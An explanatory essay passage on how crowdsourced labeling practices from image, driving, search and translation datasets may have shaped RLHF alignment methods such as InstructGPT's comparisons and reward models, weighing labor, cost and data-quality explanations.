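# How the data-labeling industry shaped the methods used to align language models

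## What alignment training asks of people, and how labor could have shaped it

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge and fluent prose but does not make it answer questions reliably. Alignment training is the further training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as people want. It depends on human judgment, which AI companies pay labelers to provide. Labelers write, mark or judge text for a model to learn from, and may be crowdworkers, contractors, employees or hired professionals. Companies often reach them through labeling vendors, which recruit and manage labelers and check their work. When researchers first needed such judgments for language models, the existing vendors and platforms had developed mostly through work on images, driving scenes and search results.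 How far that earlier work shaped the training methods is an open question.

### From predicting text to answering a request

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example of how a model responds before alignment training. Asked to "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3, the company's pretrained model, answered with more requests of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and going on to relativity, the big bang and evolution. The reply is a reasonable guess about what comes next on a web page, but it is useless as an answer. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, drew the same distinction between predicting words and doing what the user wants.

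*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats those steps as the canonical recipe.

Suppose the moon landing request comes up in the first step. A labeler writes a good answer, called a demonstration, perhaps three plain sentences about astronauts, a rocket and a walk on the Moon. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate thousands of these demonstrations, still by predicting the next word. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. Labelers had to write some of the early prompts themselves, because customers seldom sent the raw GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction.

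In the second step, the model writes several answers to a prompt and the labeler ranks them from best to worst. One answer to the moon request might be clear, another might use the word "trajectory", and a third might digress into gravity. Every pair in the ranking counts as a comparison. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Since $K$ answers contain $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a labeler would prefer.

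The third step is reinforcement learning. The model answers about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Nobody reads the answers during this step, so the labelers' judgment affects training only through the reward model. The comparisons, the reward model and reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After training, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

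### How long each judgment takes

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports how long OpenAI's labelers spent on passages of fiction. Reading a passage took about two and a half minutes. Writing a summary took another four minutes, and choosing the better of two summaries took one and a half. Because reading took up so much of the time, the team usually collected three comparisons per passage. This reduced the measured time to 1.8 minutes per comparison, compared with 6.5 minutes per written demonstration.

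Later measurements show that much depends on the material being labeled. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) used experienced labelers from the vendor Surge AI to work on summaries of Reddit posts. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) recorded people judging assistant conversations and then explaining their judgments aloud. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) gave labelers deliberately hard questions with long answers.

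| Material | Choosing between or rating answers | Fuller work on the same material | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of fiction | 1.5 min, plus 2.5 min reading | 4 min to write a summary, plus 2.5 min reading | Wu and colleagues |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 62 s | 183 s to write a critique, 196 s to write an ideal summary | *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* |
| Assistant conversations | 56–57 s | a further 275–309 s to explain the judgment | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
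| Hard questions, long answers | 419 s | 455 s with good and bad passages marked as well | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |

Comparing two short answers about the moon landing presumably takes about a minute. When the answers are long and the questions hard, choosing the better one takes seven minutes, and asking for much richer feedback adds only 9% to that time. So comparisons save much time over other kinds of feedback mainly when there is little to read.

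### Three strengths of the hypothesis

A one-minute comparison looks a lot like a microtask, the small, self-contained job, paid by the piece, that labeling platforms already handed out. It ends in a click, and a manager can check it by measuring how often two people give the same label (the agreement rate) or by planting hidden tasks with known answers (gold questions). Slow, discursive work fits such a system badly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pay per example gives people a reason to cut corners, and Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes timers that return an unfinished task to the pool for someone else to claim.

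The resemblance suggests a cause without proving one. The claim that labor shaped the methods can be made at three strengths:

- Available labor decided which methods laboratories used. Had they been able to hire teachers, editors and scientists as easily as crowdworkers, they would have trained on something other than quick comparisons.
- Available labor decided the details: the format of the question, the length of the answers, the timing of collection, and the checks on labelers.
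- Available labor affected only cost and speed. Other workers would have produced the same methods at a different price or on a different date.

InstructGPT offers an early test. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers four to nine answers at once "to speed up comparison collection". Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. The team then trained on all the pairs from each prompt together. A choice made to save labelers' time had led to a change in the reward model's loss function, which is some evidence for the claim about details.

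But anyone's time costs money, and a laboratory staffed by professors would have had even more reason to limit how much people had to read. For the hypothesis to mean more than that human attention is expensive, some feature of the methods must have depended on the available workers' skills, their contracts, or the software used to manage them.

### The hardware lottery, and where the parallel fails

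*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes the closest existing argument, but about machines. Hooker uses the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. In her main example, neural networks, most of the algorithmic parts existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at the matrix multiplication that deep networks need. The idea took off only after researchers in the 2000s borrowed graphics chips made for video games. Reusing labeling systems made for photographs on chatbot answers would be a similar accident. Hooker admits that it is hard to establish whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the labor hypothesis has the same problem.

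Labeling labor is easier to change than hardware, which weakens the parallel between them. By Hooker's figures, a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so researchers came to treat hardware as something to work around. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, chose them with a screening test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A laboratory unhappy with its labelers could rewrite the instructions or hire other people, while a neural network researcher in 1990 had no comparable way to change the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can also shape hardware by helping to design it and creating the market for it. A large customer can presumably shape a labeling vendor in the same way, and much faster.

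### Other explanations for the same methods

Comparisons may simply be better data. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on the microtask marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people on each. Some participants gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, while others said only which of two quantities was larger. Even after the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons, the direct comparisons were better on all seven tasks, and they were also faster to make. The difference was large for distances (17% errors against 46%) and small for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where the researchers measured disagreement between people.

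A comparison carries only one bit of information, though, so fewer errors per judgment don't guarantee more accurate estimates. If $n$ judgments are spread evenly over $d$ items and each numeric score has noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. With comparisons, whose noise is $\sigma_o$, this error lies between two multiples of $d\sigma_o^2/n$, and the multiples depend on how widely the items differ in quality. More judgments therefore reduce the error at the same rate for both methods, and comparisons are more accurate overall only if their noise is low enough.

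This explanation does not fully fit language models. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on ratings from 1 to 7 was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons. The Mechanical Turk participants were also crowdworkers, so part of the measured advantage may come from non-experts working quickly. Still, the idea of learning from comparisons is older than its use on language models. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. They give reasons that do not depend on any particular workforce: people can judge behavior they could not produce, and a model that only imitates demonstrations has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator.

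Some researchers also wanted RLHF as a first step toward supervising systems stronger than themselves. The clearest case is the book project. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and more than another hour to summarize it, so Wu and colleagues had a model summarize short chunks and then summarize the summaries, while labelers judged one small step at a time. The paper's stated aim was "scalable oversight", meaning a usable training signal for tasks that people can hardly evaluate unaided, although the small steps would also have suited a microtask platform very well. Ouyang and colleagues also call RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. Leike and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the method, co-wrote both papers. People with that goal would have wanted to study comparisons no matter who made them, which counts against the strongest version of the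 hypothesis but doesn't explain the details of the methods.

The timing may also have depended on when models became good enough, since choosing between two bad answers teaches a model little. In the book project, 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons did about as well as 10,000 demonstrations, but 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations. Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons become the better use of labels once the model has passed a quality threshold. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to unlock abilities GPT-3 already had, since that training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert also says that RLHF needs a strong starting model.

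OpenAI also had customers to satisfy. Fortune (2022) described the interface that sold access to GPT-3 as OpenAI's only commercial product and said it often failed to write what users wanted. OpenAI trained InstructGPT largely on those users' prompts and made it the default model. Commercial demand explains well why a company would pay for this labeling, but less well why the labelers ranked answers when they could have edited them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons were "not necessarily the most efficient" signal, and suggested edits and written critiques as alternatives.

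### Evidence that can separate the explanations

These accounts can all be partly true, and four kinds of evidence help to weigh them.

The first place to look for labor's influence is the reasons researchers give for their methods, though these need careful reading. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, advises choosing tasks "as intuitive and familiar as possible" because human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. It does not give this advice as a concession to crowdworkers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often justify their labeling choices only in part, or not at all.

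Variants that a team tried and dropped are often more informative, because the team had to decide against them. InstructGPT's labelers at first marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. The team stopped this because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. A more expert labeler would have lacked the same information. In the book project, the team briefly asked labelers for several summaries of one passage, but stopped because it feared the summaries would be too similar. That reason does concern how people work, though it would apply to skilled writers too.

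Proposals from the same period that needed different kinds of people show which alternatives researchers could already imagine. The labor supply may have held back a method that called for expert judges and never got them, but it doesn't explain the failure of a method that did get them.

The last kind of evidence is what laboratories did after they began recruiting doctors and programmers. If they had kept the same comparisons, the earlier workforce could hardly have been the reason for them. A change of method would support the hypothesis, but only weakly, since the models were changing over the same years. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on verifiable rewards. These rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, so no labeler has to judge each answer.

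## Image and driving datasets organize labeling work, 2005–2018

Amazon made labeling easy to buy online on November 2, 2005, when it opened Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very small jobs for very small payments. KubeDojo's *The Human API*, a history of the service, traces the idea to Amazon's own store, where software could not reliably spot duplicate product listings but a person comparing two pages could. In 2001 three Amazon inventors filed a patent on a system in which a program sends such questions to people and limits the time and money to spend on each. Through Mechanical Turk, Amazon sold the same arrangement to everyone, so a programmer could post thousands of questions, collect the answers and pay for them without speaking to the people who answered.

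A customer on the site posts a form with some questions, sets a price, and says how many different people should fill it in. Workers choose which forms to fill in, and the customer knows each worker only by an account number. The customer can limit a job to people who have passed a test, and can refuse to pay for answers that look wrong. The system works well for questions that take seconds and have short answers, and computer vision soon produced a very large number of these.

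### ImageNet's yes/no questions

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton began building ImageNet, a collection of photographs meant to illustrate most of the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. ImageNet is a perception dataset, a set of images, video or sensor scans labeled with what they show.

The group first planned to use students. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, give the estimate that ended this plan. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, three checks per image and a speed of two images per second, the work would take

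$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 600{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 19 years for one person who never slept. The group also considered letting algorithms do part of the sorting, but decided that a dataset made by machines could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. Mechanical Turk then provided the people. By the group's own count, 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010, though Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, put the number at about 25,000.

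*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) divided the work between software and people. For each category, software sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines, in English and four other languages, and gathered over 10,000 candidate images on average. About one in ten search results matched the category. Workers then saw a set of candidates with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked whether each image contained the object, without having to name it themselves.

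Some categories are harder than others, so the team did not ask for the same number of votes on every image. It first had at least ten people vote on each image in a small sample from the category. From this sample it worked out how likely an image was to be correct after each possible pattern of votes:

| Votes so far | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
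| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

Each remaining candidate then went to one worker after another until the probability passed a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 95%, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but three would not be enough to accept one as a Burmese cat. A separate group of people checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correct. ImageNet held 3.2 million images in 2009 and 14.2 million by August 2014 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

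Li and Deng explain that their dataset aimed for scale, while others of the time aimed for detail, such as an outline around every object. Cheap yes/no votes made that choice possible. When the team later wanted boxes around objects, it kept the questions just as small. One worker drew a box around one object, even if the photo showed six dogs. A second checked that the box fitted tightly, and a third checked whether any dog still lacked a box. Russakovsky and colleagues recommend making each task as simple as possible and the amount of work in it predictable. In a test on ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate.

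The checking steps also saved money. Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) note in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* that drawing a good box costs several times as much as checking one, so one drawing and a few checks cost less than two drawings. As with comparisons in RLHF, the saving doesn't depend on who does the work.

The datasets' contents also depended partly on what workers could label consistently. PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, had a category called "potted plant" that people found hard to mark the same way. Russakovsky and colleagues narrowed it to "flower pot" to get accurate labels from a crowd, which changed what vision programs would learn to find. This is direct evidence that the available labor determined some details of the datasets, at least in vision.

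### Four amateurs for one expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested Mechanical Turk on five language tasks. They took items that experts had already labeled and paid ten anonymous workers to label each one again. The workers rated the emotions in news headlines, scored how similar two words were, judged whether one sentence followed from another, decided which of two events came first, and picked the right sense of the word "president".

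For the emotion ratings, the researchers measured how well each expert's scores correlated with those of the other experts. They then averaged the scores of more and more amateurs until the average did as well as a typical expert. This took four amateurs overall, but only two for anger, disgust and sadness, and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten were not enough. Since 7,000 emotion labels had cost $2, a dollar bought at least 875 labels of expert quality, at four amateur labels each.

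The other jobs also went well. Ten voters got 89.7% of the sentence pairs right, where experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96%. On "president", the vote matched the official answer in 176 of 177 cases, and in the remaining case the official answer was wrong. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper on another large image dataset, similarly found that several crowdworkers together noticed more of the object types in a picture than any single expert did.

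However, Snow and colleagues had chosen tasks that suited the platform, using only multiple-choice questions and numeric answers within a fixed range. The original scheme for ordering events had fourteen possible relations, including "during" and "includes", but the researchers kept only "before" and "after". They also dropped all events expressed as nouns. The crowd's 94% accuracy was therefore on an easier task than the one on which experts had reached 77% agreement.

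The restriction to short answers is practical because four ratings of a headline can be averaged into a better rating, which can't be done with essays. Repetition can replace expertise only when the answers can be combined, which favors choices and scores over writing. This is probably the most important reason the crowd system suited the comparisons in RLHF better than the demonstrations.

### Checking anonymous workers

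By 2010 companies were selling the quality checks as a service. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) shows how the parts worked together. Le worked for CrowdFlower, which ran customers' jobs on Mechanical Turk and other sources of labor, and Edmonds worked for eBay. Workers sorted an online retailer's search results into four groups: matching, not matching, unrelated to the search, and spam. For the search "iphone", an iPhone matched and an iPhone case did not. Workers were paid 20 cents for 25 results, which the researchers considered extremely high for Mechanical Turk.

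New workers first had to train on 20 gold questions that the retailer's experts had already answered. After each mistake, the system showed the right answer and the reason for it. Of the 255 people who came to the task, 149 did this training and 116 passed. After training, every 20 real questions came with five more gold ones. The system warned workers whose accuracy dropped too low and blocked them if they didn't improve. Five workers who had stayed above the accuracy limit judged each real result, and a majority vote decided its label.

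Checks on this scale added a lot of work. A task for *LSUN* (2015), a later image dataset, contained 150 new images and 55 included only for quality control, so over a quarter of the work produced no new labels.

Workers also learned from the gold questions which answers to expect. In the retailer's test data, 83% of the results were "not matching", so a worker could score 83% by always giving that answer. The team varied how often "not matching" was the right answer in the gold questions. The five-person vote was most accurate when "matching" and "not matching" came up about equally often. It scored 87.7%, about five percentage points better than always answering "not matching". When the gold questions were as lopsided as the real ones, accuracy fell to 85%.

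A gold question needs an answer that everyone accepts. Kovashka and colleagues point out that an expert must first supply that answer, and that workers can't be expected to score perfectly on tasks as hard as telling bird breeds apart. Google's patent filing *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes software that automatically removes gold questions that prove too subjective. Removing them keeps the test fair but limits it to clear cases. Summaries have no official best version, so OpenAI later compared its labelers with its own researchers instead.

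Low pay and heavy checking reinforced each other. *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011) reports that effective wages on Mechanical Turk were often a dollar an hour or less. It attributes this to anonymity, since customers could not tell careful workers from careless ones and so would not pay the careful ones more. Raising pay was not a simple solution, because Le and colleagues expected unusually high pay to attract people who clicked at random. It was easier for customers to hide a few test questions in the work and ask five people the same question.

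### What a majority vote assumes

The case for asking several people rests on a simple calculation. Suppose three labelers each give the right answer 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If labelers are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94.2% of the time. This assumes that the question has one correct answer and that the labelers make their mistakes independently.

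Independence often fails because some questions mislead most labelers. Suppose three quarters of the items are easy, and each labeler gets 95% of them right, while the rest are tricky, and each labeler gets only 35% right. The average is still 80%, but a majority of three is now right only 81.5% of the time. Adding more labelers lowers the accuracy further. A very large crowd would get every easy item right and every tricky one wrong, which is 75% accuracy. Le and colleagues also warn that labelers may agree for reasons other than the label being correct. They may share a cultural bias, read an ambiguous question the same way, or be cheating together.

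Better statistical methods can account for differences in workers' skill. Snow and colleagues used gold questions to estimate how often each worker was right and then weighted the votes. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy $p$ gets the weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. One person who is right 80% of the time then outvotes three who are right 60% of the time, and someone who guesses at random gets zero weight. A fuller version, which also tracked the kinds of mistakes each worker tended to make, raised accuracy by about four percentage points on the sentence pairs. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method Dawid and Skene published in the 1970s that estimates each person's pattern of mistakes from the answers alone, without gold questions. But this method also assumes that every item has one true label and that labelers err independently given that label.

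In their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, which grew out of work on medical text, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty rejected the idea that each example has a single true label. Careful readers may disagree about whether a sentence says that a drug treats a disease, because the sentence is vague or the categories overlap. Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping the full spread of answers, which a majority vote discards, and using it to measure how clear each sentence was. They also argued that long guidelines can produce agreement by hiding real ambiguity.

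ImageNet had made limited use of disagreement between labelers. Deng and colleagues treated the number of votes a category needed as a measure of its difficulty, and concluded that a category whose images never won a majority was hard to illustrate. But they still used disagreement only to decide which images to leave out. That is mostly harmless for a photo of a cat, which either is a Burmese or isn't, but two people who disagree about which chatbot answer is better may both be accurately reporting what they want.

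### Driving data and the managed workforce

Self-driving cars created demand for a slower kind of labeling. A car's software has to locate every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, so labelers drew boxes around all of them in each frame of video from every camera. Many of the cars also carry lidar, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a three-dimensional cloud of points. Labelers had to find the points that belonged to an object, such as a motorcycle, and put a box around them.

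In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) follows a Kenyan graduate he calls Joe. Joe started at CloudFactory, a company with call-center-like offices in Kenya and Nepal, where he earned $1.20 an hour. Each box he drew was a small, repetitive job, but labeling a few seconds of driving footage took eight hours and paid about $10. Samasource, a nonprofit that later became the company Sama, also employed people in Nairobi to mark up driving scenes. Appen, an Australian company that had started with speech data in the 1990s, relied more on contractors who worked from home.

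In 2016 Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which later helped OpenAI recruit the InstructGPT labelers. Scale's own labelers mostly knew it as Remotasks, a separate website that did not mention Scale. Dzieza places Remotasks between the offices and the open marketplaces. Anyone could sign up, but they had to pass exams and training courses before working, and the company monitored them afterward. In 2019 Joe began running a boot camp in Nairobi for new labelers. It took 50 recruits every two weeks, and more than half usually dropped out. Most Remotasks jobs paid by the piece, from a few cents to several dollars. Kenyan labelers said they had averaged about $5 to $10 an hour when the site first arrived, but by early 2023 those Dzieza interviewed were making $1 to $3.

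The training taught people to follow a client's rules exactly. One labeler described the job as learning to think like a robot. When Dzieza himself signed up in 2023 to label clothes in photos, the instructions ran to 43 pages. Shoes counted but flippers did not, and a shirt's reflection in a mirror counted as a shirt. A former Scale employee told him that such rulebooks grow when the client looks at the first thousand images and finds cases nobody had thought of, and its engineers start to argue. Milagros Miceli, who studies data work, said that models need thousands of examples that people have categorized with perfect consistency.

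These companies gave AI laboratories more choice than Mechanical Turk had. A customer could now send a vendor a set of rules and expect it to find workers, train them and keep checking their work. But the vendors' courses and exams mainly taught and tested consistent labeling, a skill much more useful for marking where a motorcycle ends in an image than for judging whether an explanation would make sense to a six-year-old.

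### Search results and translations

Images and driving scenes made up much of the business, but people had been paid to judge text from the start. Amazon's original problem involved comparing product listings, and all five of Snow's jobs used language. Yahoo's travel and shopping sites also needed people to check business records. A 2007 paper, *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data*, describes how reviewers sorted listings into categories and decided whether two records referred to the same thing. Snow and colleagues report that the reviewers in that project were highly accurate at matching hotel names.

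Search companies needed a steady supply of such judgments. Google and Microsoft used contractors such as Lionbridge and Appen to find people who rated search results from home, often for months or years and with long written guidelines. Raters graded single results or chose the better of two result pages shown side by side. Researchers also tried side-by-side comparisons with crowdworkers. The *Proceedings of the SIGIR 2010 Workshop on Crowdsourcing for Search Evaluation* (2010) contain one paper on how crowdworkers behave when making such choices and another in which crowdworkers compared pieces of music.

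By the time researchers wanted people to compare a language model's answers, asking which of two texts was better was already an ordinary request, so they didn't have to adapt it from image labeling. This makes it less likely that researchers chose comparisons because labeling companies could offer nothing else.

Machine translation researchers have used both scores and rankings to evaluate their systems. At WMT, an annual competition, people judge translations produced by different systems. In 2006 the judges scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for accuracy of meaning, but they often disagreed. The organizers tried ranking in 2007, found that people agreed more, and soon made it the main method. A judge typically put five translations of a sentence in order, much as InstructGPT's labelers later did with answers. In 2016 and 2017 WMT switched back to scores, now on a scale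 from 0 to 100. The organizers averaged large numbers of these ratings and caught careless judges by including deliberately damaged translations, which should get lower scores than the originals.

Under the labor hypothesis, we would expect crowdworkers to make comparisons and experts to use more demanding formats. But at WMT, researchers from the competing teams did most of the ranking, and crowdworkers became more important when the competition moved to scores. The organizers had turned to ranking because people agreed more when ranking, a reason that would apply to almost any group of judges. This is also consistent with experiments on Mechanical Turk, where Shah and colleagues found fewer errors in comparisons than in scores.

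For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators marked individual errors in the output of systems from the 2020 WMT competition. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) used the same method, with a penalty of five points for a major error, one point for a minor error, and a tenth of a point for a minor punctuation error. The translators' scores for the 2020 systems correlated weakly with WMT's quick crowd scores and ranked the systems quite differently. Many automatic measures, which compare translations by computer, agreed with the translators better than the crowd did.

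Professional translators who marked errors found a large gap in quality between human and machine translations. Crowdworkers had not found one, and neither had professional translators who used simpler rating methods. The researchers needed both skilled people and a format that made them look for specific mistakes. The translators still differed in their judgments. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, which was significantly better than under the simpler methods.

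This makes it harder to blame the workforce alone for what quick judgments miss. A laboratory could have hired experts and still lost much of what they knew by asking them for a single score or choice, and the lower price would have been a reason to do so. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* had professional translators mark errors for its main results, but used simple scores from professionals for its secondary experiments because they were cheaper and faster to collect.

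## Proposals for quick judgments and proposals for skilled judges, 2017–2021

Between 2017 and 2021, alignment researchers faced a choice much like the one in machine translation between quick crowd scores and careful marking of errors. Some of the training methods they proposed needed only a few seconds of an ordinary person's attention at a time, while others needed people who could follow a long argument or break a hard question into easier ones. The same researchers often proposed both kinds. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote a paper on learning from comparisons in 2017 and two papers on more demanding methods in 2018.

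### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can keep score, as in chess, but it is hard to write a formula that gives a robot points for scrambling an egg properly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people supply the score instead. They had four aims for their method:

- It should work on tasks where people can recognize good behavior but can't necessarily demonstrate it.
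- Non-experts should be able to do the teaching.
- It should scale to large problems.
- It should use people's feedback economically.

A labeling platform would also have wanted teachers who didn't need to be experts and a method that needed little feedback from them. But the researchers wanted to limit feedback because of how reinforcement learning works. An agent, meaning a program that acts in a game or simulation, may need thousands of hours of practice, and people can't watch and score all of it.

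The method has three parts, which run at the same time. The agent practices, trying to get high scores from a reward model. Software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from this practice and shows them to a person, who presses an arrow key to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The reward model learns from these choices, and its new scores change what the agent does next.

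To save people's time, the researchers trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. The size of the difference was only a rough guide to which pairs were worth asking about, and on some tasks this method worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two clips shows which one is better but not by how much, and the agent needs a number for each action. To get numbers from these choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to analyze paired comparisons.

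At each step $t$ of a clip, the agent makes an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the reward model gives this step a score $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$. Adding up the scores for all the steps gives a total for each clip, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P_1 = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if the first clip is ahead by 1 point, and 95% if it is ahead by 3. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

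Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the choices people made. It does this by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat P_1 + \mu_2 \log \hat P_2 \right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, and $\mu_2$ is the reverse. Both are ½ for a tie. The researchers threw out the "can't tell" answers. Suppose the model gave the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose that clip and 1.31 if they chose the other, in which case training moves the scores further to correct the error.

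People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the better clip is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to $0.9\hat P_1 + 0.05$ and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. For a pair whose totals differ by 10 points, this reduces the loss from one wrong key press from 10 to about 3.

The 10% allowance is much cruder than gold questions because it treats all labelers as equally careless and all clips as equally easy to misjudge, but it doesn't require questions with known answers. InstructGPT's reward model later used the same relation between scores and choices, applied to whole answers instead of clips.

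### What the contractors did

For most of the experiments, the researchers hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and gave them a description of one or two sentences for each task. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's center moved further to the right or, if that was a tie, was higher. For the Atari video games, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. The general rule was to choose the clip in which "better things happen".

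Contractors answered the average question in 3 to 5 seconds. The robot tasks took 700 comparisons each, so

$$700 \times 3 \text{ s} = 35 \text{ minutes} \quad \text{and} \quad 700 \times 5 \text{ s} \approx 58 \text{ minutes}$$

| Tasks | Comparisons per task | People's time per task | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | 35–58 min | Contractors, with a researcher for two of the tasks | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
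| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | About 5 hours | Contractors | Clear progress on most games, but the agent never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Three new behaviors, including a backflip | 800–1,300 | About an hour | The researchers | The agents learned all three, one of them less reliably |

The researchers also ran the experiments with software that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, a person's comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as the software's. On a four-legged robot called Ant, people did better than the software, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On Atari, people's comparisons often did only about as well as 40% fewer comparisons by the software. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, or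 worked at an uneven pace.

Pace mattered because the agent's behavior kept changing. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people should give feedback throughout training, so the contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and messaged a researcher if the server ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule, progress on Hopper became irregular. Contractors normally picked up small jobs whenever they liked, so this arrangement was awkward, but the algorithm required it.

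The researchers also chose the length of the clips to save time. People needed a moment to understand any clip, so single frames were a poor use of their attention. Beyond a certain length, the time to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. Any rater would have needed that initial moment, so this choice had more to do with human attention than with the labor market.

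Even the advantage of comparisons over scores depended only partly on the people available to make them. The researchers found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. But when software supplied perfect comparisons and scores in place of people, comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true scores varied so widely in size that a model had trouble predicting them. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

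Labor costs probably affected what the researchers tried to improve. They estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor, for five hours at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, they saw diminishing returns in further reducing the number of comparisons. If they had needed experts at $100 an hour, the labor would have cost $500, 20 times as much as the computing, and they would have had a strong reason to keep looking for methods that needed less feedback.

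### Older research on preferences

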